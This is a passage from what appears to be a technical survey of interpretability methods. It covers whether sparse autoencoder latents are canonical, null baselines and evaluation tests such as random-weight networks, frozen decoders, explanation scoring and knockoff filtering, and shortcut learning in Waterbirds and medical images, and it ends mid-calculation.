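In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Paulo and Belrose's results cast doubt on uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested the other two conditions.

To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the error in reconstructing GPT-2's activations. The error usually fell when a latent contributed new information and rose when it only repeated what the smaller SAE already represented. Comparing SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, they classed a latent in the larger SAE as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. This was true of 657 latents, or 43%. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller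 SAE had missed this information altogether, since its reconstructions were noticeably worse on inputs that activated the latent.

To test whether an SAE's latents can be broken down into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the latents' directions. It described each of the 49,152 latents as a sum of about four from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. The parts of the Albert Einstein latent included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E". Those of the rugby latent included sports, words starting with "R" and references to Ireland.

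These parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Still, a language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

A latent that breaks down into parts can still be coherent, just as "red and round" is a sensible category made of two attributes. Everything that activates the Einstein latent may concern Einstein. The finding is stronger evidence against the idea that a larger SAE will eventually find the network's smallest units. A meta-SAE can't identify those units either, because its results depend on its size and sparsity. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

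### Changes to the training method

Some researchers have tried to fix these faults by changing how SAEs learn. In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs, in which a small dictionary is part of one or more larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activations on its own. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". The general latent then has to fire on "short", because no other latent in that dictionary can supply the missing direction.

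This reduces the incentive for absorption, but the two calculations above suggest that it also makes hedging more likely, because a small dictionary has no latents for many attributes. The general latent might therefore fire on all the right words but have a direction that includes components specific to the most common of those words.

Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs for vision models in 2025 to reduce the disagreement between runs. These SAEs build each latent's direction as a weighted average of real data points, which limits how much the result can vary with the seed. However, some of the agreement then comes from this restriction, so two runs can agree on categories that the network does not use.

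### Matching many latents to many categories

Zhang and colleagues question whether each latent should match one human category. They treat latents and categories as sets of inputs. A latent's set contains every input that activates it, and several latents together define the smaller set of inputs that activate all of them. A category may therefore need several latents to define it, and each of those latents may also help define other categories.

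A single latent in a ReLU sparse autoencoder can provably separate a category from everything else only if the convex hull of its members (the smallest convex region that contains them) doesn't touch the convex hull of the non-members. Several latents together can do so under the weaker condition that no non-member lies in the convex hull of the members. In one artificial example where other clusters surrounded the target, the best single latent had an F1 score of 0.41, while seven latents together scored 0.89.

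The advantage was less consistent on real data. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, combining five latents in one ReLU SAE raised the F1 score from 0.45 to 0.77. But for 12 of the 15 categories of photographs and review sentences, a single TopK latent gave the best overall score. In a TopK SAE, whether a latent fires also depends on which other latents have higher scores, so even a single latent can have a complicated boundary.

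Zhang and colleagues then compared 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with the letters and short prefixes that tokens begin with. For each letter, they considered the latents that fired on at least 70% of tokens starting with that letter, and chose the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen latents approximately matched their letter, and most were broader. For example, the latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to mean roughly "B near the start". A rule describing this latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a rule can score well on a sample and still be a poor match for the latent.

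The latents also did not preserve the hierarchy of spellings. Every token that starts with "tw" also starts with "t", but the latent for "tw" came under the one for "w". Of 58,104 such pairs, only 0.8% kept the expected order. Categories of meaning did better in a separate test. Zhang and colleagues paired each latent with a broader one that contained most of its tokens, keeping only broader latents that were still fairly specific. Of these pairs, 70% reflected a real relationship, such as Reuters and CNN under news media.

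Combinations of latents sometimes produced new categories. One latent responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs for sorting. Together they picked out words for adding, inserting and deleting, with an F1 score of 0.94. Other combinations had no apparent meaning, even when the latents fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance, so frequent co-occurrence does not guarantee a coherent category.

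On this view, calling a unit polysemantic only means that it matches several categories that people have words for. Zhang and colleagues discuss a 2026 argument by Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who presented neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 as a detector of cats and cars. He now thinks that it detects a single shape common to both. If so, the neuron's category is coherent but has no name. However, the images that he and his co-authors had generated to excite the neuron supported the original interpretation. Testing the neuron on pictures that contain the proposed shape but no cat or car would help decide between the two interpretations.

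The set-theoretic account measures whether two groupings match, but not whether either is coherent. Its definitions count any set of inputs as a concept, including Murphy and Medin's set of tigers and armchairs. The account can show that a latent's category differs from "starts with B", but we need another criterion to judge whether that category is coherent.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer a more optimistic explanation for the variation between SAEs. They suppose that a network builds each activation vector from a fixed set of directions, or atoms. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of atom *i* and *z<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is how strongly it is present in input *x*, then

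$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

Each input contains at most *K* of the *M* atoms. Peng and colleagues prove that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any dictionary with fewer than *M* directions that describes every input exactly must use at least 2*K* directions for at least one input.

To illustrate the pressure towards separate atoms, they imagine someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree on its own and has to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The same reasoning counts against a latent for "cat or car", because the SAE would need another latent to cancel the car's part of the direction when reconstructing a cat.

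Real SAEs have too few latents for every atom, so Peng and colleagues also prove what an undersized one should learn. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that atom *i* is present, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. An SAE with *m* latents and the right sparsity recovers atom *i* if

$$p_i \ge C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M)$$

where *C* is a constant. An atom therefore has to be common compared with everything the SAE has no room for. Larger SAEs leave out less, so they should keep the common atoms they had and add rarer ones. The theorem requires that any two atoms sometimes occur separately, though Peng and colleagues prove a similar result for simple hierarchies.

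They tested three predictions on the Gemini embedding model and on Nemotron, an embedding model based on Llama:

- Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share latents for atoms that are common in both. Pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal component analysis gave at most 15% and usually almost none.
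- Large SAEs should recover both general categories and their subcategories. For prefixes, places and species, average accuracy at every level was highest in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

The third prediction implies that a general latent lost through splitting can return in a larger SAE. Peng and colleagues found such a case in the Gemini model for inputs that start with "a". The table shows how often the latent that best matched this category fired on inputs with four longer prefixes.

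| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, other latents had taken over most inputs starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", and their directions combined the general category with the specific one. The loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. In this case, the limit on active latents seems to have caused the splitting, as in the calculation for "short".

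These results weaken the claim that SAE latents are arbitrary, but they don't establish that atoms exist. Between 41% and 74% of directions had no match when the training texts differed. Under the theory, these could be rare atoms or mixtures, so it is hard to refute with the overlap alone. Peng and colleagues break down mixtures using latents from their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, but those latents might split further in a larger SAE. They tested only embedding models, and suggest repeating the tests on the internal activations of other language models.

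Agreement between the two embedding models was lower still. The largest SAEs for Gemini and Nemotron had about 11,000 pairs of latents whose activations correlated at 0.7 or more, about 8% of each SAE's latents. The matches included recognisable categories such as trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and species of milkvetch. Matched latents are better candidates for coherent categories than latents found in only one network, although both models learned from human text.

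### Concepts without a unit of their own

A network might also use a human concept without storing it in any single unit. Freiesleben argues that a part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active for instances of the concept and removing or changing it affects the network's ability to use the concept. For example, a unit for addition should be active whenever the network adds, and removing it should make the network fail at sums it could do before.

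Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts, but that the evidence that individual units represent them is weak. Proposed units are often only weakly active for the concept and don't play its role in the network's predictions. His argument concerns a network's own units, such as neurons. SAEs are partly an attempt to avoid this problem by looking for directions that several neurons share.

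A latent can also fail the same two conditions, as the example of "short" shows. Latent 6510 is active for most words that start with S but not for "short", where the information about the first letter comes through latent 1085 instead. Yet Gemma can name the first letter of all these words, and a linear probe can read it from the activations. The network can apply the category correctly even though no single latent in that SAE corresponds to it.

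## Tests against random and arbitrary baselines

A linear probe can read a word's first letter from Gemma's activations, but a flexible enough probe can also learn randomly assigned labels. A score in interpretability research is therefore evidence of a learned concept only if a null baseline, something known to lack that concept, scores lower.

The size of the difference between the trained and untrained networks' pass rates also matters. Suppose 90% of latents from a trained network pass a test, and 85% of latents from an untrained network also pass. Passing then multiplies the odds that a latent reflects training by only 90/85, or about 1.06. If only 9% of the untrained network's latents passed, the odds would rise tenfold.

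A baseline must also remove the factor whose effect is being tested. Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a network with random weights shows what the SAE finds when the network has learned nothing. Using a random SAE shows how much of a score comes from the network's activations without the SAE's training.

### Probes and concept vectors

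In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Take a probe trained to name parts of speech. In the control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it, so "dog" might always be class 7 and "run" always class 2. Grammar is no help here, and the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The measure they proposed is

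$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 70% on the control task, while a larger probe scores 96% and 92%. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 4 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe. Its accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that the activations separate nouns from verbs.

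Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in 2018 to measure whether a user-chosen concept affects an image classifier's output. The user supplies pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and random pictures, and a linear classifier learns to separate the activations that the two sets produce at one layer. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents "striped". The TCAV score for "zebra" is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in this direction raises the network's output for "zebra".

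Any direction has a TCAV score, even one that separates two sets of random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure many times with different random pictures and used a statistical test to check whether the scores for stripes differed from those of random directions.

Beating random directions doesn't establish which concept a direction represents. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that a set of examples can't single out one concept, because the same examples fall under many. A network shown pictures of planes may be detecting shiny tubes with horizontal bars. Because the pictures fit both concepts, the resulting direction will beat random ones whichever of the two the network has learned. More examples help only if they fit one concept and not the other, as a picture of a metal pipe would.

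Räz recommends looking for the same concept with several methods that have different weaknesses. He also suggests synthetic datasets that label intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as classes. Agreement between methods makes a finding more credible, but methods that rely on the same pictures could all make the same error, such as misidentifying tubes as planes.

### Intruder tests

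Latents come without labels, so researchers usually test whether the inputs that activate a latent belong together. In an intruder test, a person or a language model sees several inputs that activate the latent and one intruder that doesn't, and tries to pick out the intruder. With four activating inputs and one intruder, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

An arbitrary union can do well on this test. Imagine a latent that fires equally often on passages about weddings and passages about railways. If you draw four of these passages at random, the chance that all four share a topic is 1/8, and the intruder is then obvious. The chance of two on each topic is 3/8, and the intruder is obvious again, because a recipe is the odd one out among two weddings and two railways. Only a split of three and one, which has a chance of 1/2, leaves two lone passages to choose between. A careful judge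 would therefore succeed

$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

of the time. This is far above 20%, although the category is gerrymandered. A better baseline would be the score of a latent that someone had made by joining two unrelated ones.

### Explanation scoring and its illusions

Testing thousands of latents by hand is impractical, so researchers have language models describe them and score the descriptions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a common version of this procedure. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read up to 15 of the texts that activated a latent most strongly and wrote a short description. A separate copy of the model then used the description to judge whether each of 100 texts activated the latent. Half did, at varying strengths, and the other half were random texts that did not.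 The score was the share of correct judgements.

Suppose the imaginary latent fires strongly on weddings and weakly on railways. The describing model is given only texts with the strongest activations, so it labels the latent "weddings". If the scoring model's activating texts are also limited to the strongest, it classifies all 50 of them correctly, along with nearly all the random texts. The latent then scores almost 100%, even though neither stage included its activations on railways.

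Including weaker activations reduces the illusion without removing it. If a share *a* of the 50 activating texts concerns weddings, and none of the random texts does, the score is

$$\frac{50a + 50}{100} = \frac{1 + a}{2}$$

| Activating texts about weddings | Score for the description "weddings" |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.60 |

Fully trained SAEs scored about 0.90 on average in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues. A latent that fires on something unrelated a fifth of the time would score just as well.

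Descriptions that are too broad can also score well when tested against random texts. If a latent fired only on wedding vows, the description "weddings" would still exclude almost every random text. A good score therefore doesn't show that the latent fires on everything its description covers.

### Sensitivity to new inputs of the same kind

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such gaps directly. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, including the ten strongest they had found. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar passages without seeing any description of the latent. Sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate the latent.

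In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million latents, most of the latents tested had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. The correlation between sensitivity and explanation scores was only 0.24.

The generated passages might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare passages with the original examples without knowing where the passages came from. The raters called 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to be gaps in the latents.

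Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger. Absorption would produce this pattern, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the latents that absorption affects as gerrymandered.

The 82 latents are 6% of the well-described ones, and the share could differ in the SAE as a whole. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This removed 79% of their sample and may have favoured simple latents.

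Sensitivity also doesn't reveal an arbitrary union when one half dominates the examples. For the imaginary latent, the language model would write ten passages about weddings, all ten would activate the latent, and its sensitivity would be 1. A latent that activates on a single word in a network with random weights would probably have high sensitivity too.

### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues compared trained and random versions of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They produced the random versions in three ways:

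- They redrew all the weights at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix.
- They redrew all the weights except the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent tokens at the network's input and output.
- They used the models' saved weights from before training began.

They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector every time it occurred.

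For each SAE, they scored descriptions of 100 latents using fuzzing, in which a language model reads a description and passages with marked tokens, then judges whether the marked tokens activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for the noise control stayed close to chance. The control shows that a description can fail this test when words have no consistent vectors.

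A likely source of the readable latents is the text itself. Even with random weights, a network receives the same input vector whenever the word "Tuesday" occurs, so an SAE can find a latent for "Tuesday". To measure how specific latents were to single tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated their entropy. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, this is

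$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. Entropy tended to be lower in the random networks, where latents did not become more complex with depth.

Entropy can therefore reveal a difference that explanation scores miss, but a latent can have high entropy without being abstract or coherent. The latents from the noise control also had high entropy, and so would a latent that activated on both weddings and railways.

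Random networks don't always do so well. In the smallest Pythia models, latents from random networks had lower explanation scores than those from trained networks, and Bricken's group found a clear difference in one-layer networks. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because each of its concepts occurs rarely, so text already has the kind of sparse structure an SAE is designed to find, whereas useful concepts in chess need not be rare.

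### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues reversed this design by keeping the trained network and making part of the SAE random. They trained three kinds of baseline:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine with the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
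- With a *frozen encoder*, the encoder's weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

Besides explanation scoring, they used two tests from *SAEBench*. Sparse probing selects the latent that best distinguishes, say, positive reviews from negative ones, and measures how accurately it predicts the label. Guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing test replaces some latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

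In the main comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the baselines scored 0.87 on explanations, while fully trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored 0.90. The baselines scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, and the trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. The baseline scores for probing and editing come from different baselines. These results are for one common type of SAE in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

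| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it never moves Paris but preserves every other fact, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to the score for no edit at all. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and in 20 of 30 on editing, which makes it too strong to claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. But the gaps are small, so a good score reported without a baseline is weak evidence that the SAE learned anything from training.

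The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. An explanation score depends only on which inputs activate a latent. The encoder determines this, and in the first two baselines it is trained freely. The score of 0.87 therefore doesn't show that latents with random activation patterns are easy to describe. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

A soft-frozen direction can also move a long way. If it has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, the part at right angles to the start can have a length of

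$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A soft-frozen latent could have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction the network has learned, which is about 30 times as large. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary target, but 0.6 may be enough to change the network's output. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, though the tighter limit still allows a learned part of length 0.31.

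### A test with known directions

Nobody knows which directions a language model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. Then they trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents, and measured how close the nearest latent came to each true direction.

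When all the directions were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that an SAE with too few latents will learn mainly the common directions, but these SAEs had one latent for every direction. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its latents don't match the directions that produced those activations.

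This artificial space may be more crowded than a real one. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so the overlap with 20 active directions adds up to about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, almost half the strength of a direction that is present. The same calculation gives 0.26 for 160 active directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so real directions might be easier to recover, if networks have them. TopK succeeded in the artificial test, but on Gemma, partly frozen TopK SAEs again did about as well as fully trained ones.

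### Matching latents to human annotations

Some measures do separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared latents from SAEs applied to activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, with attributes that people had already labelled in photographs. Some photographs showed birds, labelled with details such as the pattern on the breast, and others showed everyday scenes, labelled with the objects in them.

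For each attribute, they looked for the latent that best agreed with the labels, as measured by

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

The F1 score penalises a latent both for firing on unrelated passages and for missing relevant ones. If the imaginary latent fires on all 100 passages about weddings and on 100 about railways, its F1 score for "wedding" is 200/300, or 0.67. A latent that fires on only 60 of the wedding passages and nothing else scores 120/160, or 0.75. Because an SAE may split an attribute between latents, Klotz and colleagues also tested groups of up to three latents, counting a group as active if any of its members fired.

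They then used an image-editing model to make pairs of bird pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast. If a latent stands for "spotted", it should switch on when the spots appear. Their score for this is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each Δ is the change in the share of pictures that activate the matched latents, for the attribute that the edit adds and for the one it removes. Suppose the "spotted" latents go from firing on 10% of the pictures to 60%, while the "solid" latents go from 70% to 30%. The score is then 0.5 − (−0.4), or 0.9. For the everyday scenes, the edits only removed objects, so only Δ<sub>rem</sub> counted.

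Both measures dropped clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three older measures failed this check on at least one of the two datasets. One of them, which measures how well an SAE preserves the neighbours of each point in activation space, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

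These results are compatible with those of Korznikov and colleagues because the baselines differ. The untrained SAE had learned nothing, whereas a partly frozen SAE has learned a good deal and might also match human labels well. The comparison also kept the image models' trained weights, so it doesn't show whether annotation matching would distinguish a trained network from one with random weights.

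Karvonen and colleagues provide some further evidence that tests with labelled concepts are informative. In sparse probing, all their SAEs did significantly better than single entries of the activation vector, which scored 0.65 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. But the frozen decoder scored 0.69 in the same layer on a test from the same benchmark, so single entries are easy to beat. SAE designs also differed by 30% to 40% on the measures of absorption and of how well an SAE isolates an unwanted correlation. These differences between trained designs show that the measures are sensitive to how an SAE learns, but they don't show how a random SAE would score.

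A latent can also match an annotated attribute by chance. This is more likely in an SAE with more latents, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Even after this correction, the match scores for TopK SAEs on bird pictures improved up to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the matched latents probably responded to things that accompany an attribute in photographs rather than to the attribute itself.

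The method also depends on which attributes someone has labelled. Räz raises this objection to network dissection, an older method that compares neurons with a fixed list of visual concepts. If a network uses a concept that isn't on the list, the best match will be wrong, however well it scores. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, which nobody had thought to look for, would probably have had no correct match.

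### Knockoffs and false discoveries

Searching many latents for ones that predict a label produces false discoveries even when each test is sound. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents and none is related to whether a film review is positive. If a researcher tests each latent at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,640 will pass by chance.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method called knockoff filtering, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. The test used 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M. It has four steps:

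1. Record how strongly each latent responds to each sentence.
2. Generate a knockoff for each latent, a column of artificial activations that correlates with the other latents as the original does. The labels play no part in this, so the knockoff has no information of its own about sentiment.
3. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, and compare the weight *β<sub>j</sub>* that it puts on latent *j* with the weight on the latent's knockoff:

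$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

4. Keep the latents for which *W<sub>j</sub>* is at least some threshold.

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by at least *t* is therefore an estimate of how many useless latents win by at least *t*. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below *q*, the method uses the smallest threshold *t* for which

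$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With *q* = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. The formula then allows at most 11 latents to fall below their knockoffs by at least that much, since (1 + 11)/129 is just under 0.1.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The method supports the first claim, which covers the 129 latents that passed the threshold, but not the second, because a latent can also miss the threshold when its effect is weak or the data are limited. Of the 512 latents, 332 beat their knockoffs. If useless latents win no more often than they lose, the surplus of wins suggests that at least 150 or so latents, about 30%, are useful. A latent that duplicates others also counts as useless here, even if it plainly concerns sentiment.

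The guarantee depends on how realistic the knockoffs are. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, but some of the latents were zero on more than 90% of the sentences. The test also detects only association, so a latent that responds to the names of popular actors could pass if favourable reviews mention those actors more often.

### Which test catches which failure

Shortcuts pass most of these tests because they reflect real correlations in the data. Grass appears with cows in many photographs, so a latent for grass can beat random labels, random weights and knockoffs, and is also easy to describe. Klotz and colleagues' paired images are the exception, because they change one attribute and keep the others the same.

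| Test | Gerrymandered category | Shortcut | Method artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control task | No | No | Yes, if the probe memorises labels |
| TCAV with random pictures | No | No | Yes, if the direction is no better than chance |
| Intruder test | Sometimes, but unions can score well | No | No |
| Explanation scoring | Partly, if the test includes weak activations | No | No |
| Sensitivity | Gaps, but not always unions | No | Gaps that the SAE introduced |
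| Random network weights | No | No | Yes, if the grouping needs no learning by the network |
| Partly frozen SAE | No | No | Yes, if the score needs little learning by the SAE |
| Annotation matching | Yes, for labelled attributes | Only with paired images | Yes, with an untrained SAE as the baseline |
| Knockoffs | No | No | Yes, if the link to the label is due to chance |

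## Finding coherent but accidental cues in trained models

Some photographs of horses have a copyright tag in one corner. "Photographs with a copyright tag" is a coherent category, since the tag is easy to define, learn and recognise in new pictures. If many of the horse pictures in a collection have the tag and few others do, a classifier can use the tag to find horses and will easily beat a null baseline, as will one that detects cows by the grass. To find out whether the classifier relies on the tag, someone has to test it on pictures that have a horse or the tag but not both.

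Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to subtle facial expressions. He could no longer answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset in which the background is a known shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of landbirds are in front of a forest. The group sizes below come from *ExMap* (2024), and the last column shows how a classifier that used only the background would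 do.

| Group | Training pictures | Share | Accuracy from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

In the test set, half the pictures of each kind of bird have a land background and half have a water background, but Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they calculate average accuracy. The background rule therefore has an average accuracy of 95.0%, although it gets every picture in two of the groups wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%.

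A standard image classifier, ResNet50, reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. The rare groups are so small that if accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 100% to 60%, the average would drop by less than half a percentage point. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, since the network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It may have memorised these exceptions without learning what they had in common with other waterbirds.

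When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Both figures are close to what the background rule would give, so the network probably relied heavily on the background at that stage.

Sagawa and colleagues reduced this reliance with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

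$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, *P<sub>g</sub>* is the data in group *g* and ℓ is the loss on one example. When the network could fit every training picture, the loss was close to zero in every group, so the method made no difference on one of the researchers' datasets and only some difference on Waterbirds. It worked much better with a strong penalty on large weights or with early stopping. The table shows the results after the researchers tuned each method.

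| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Showing every group equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Average accuracy fell because the background really does predict the label in most of the pictures.

Both of the other methods require someone to know the cue and label it in every training picture, although the labels can be rough. In a second task, the network had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender was the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with labels for lipstick and added four distracting attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, while it was 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for a standard network trained with the same penalty.

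Worst-group accuracy also depends on which examples are in each group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the minority group of Waterbirds, and most existing methods did notably worse. One of them, PDE, had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 35% after the change.

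### A hospital as a shortcut

Medical images also contain accidental cues, which may be much harder to see than a lake. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2022) cites a pneumonia detector that worked poorly at new hospitals because the network had learned to identify which hospital each training image came from.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much a classifier can gain from this. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 300 show pneumonia at the first hospital and 20 at the second. A classifier that recognises only the hospital gives every X-ray from the first a high score and every X-ray from the second a low one. A common measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The first hospital supplies 300 of the 320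 positive cases and 700 of the 1,680 negative ones, so

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{300}{320}\cdot\tfrac{980}{1680} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{300}{320}\cdot\tfrac{700}{1680} + \tfrac{20}{320}\cdot\tfrac{980}{1680}\right) \approx 0.76$$

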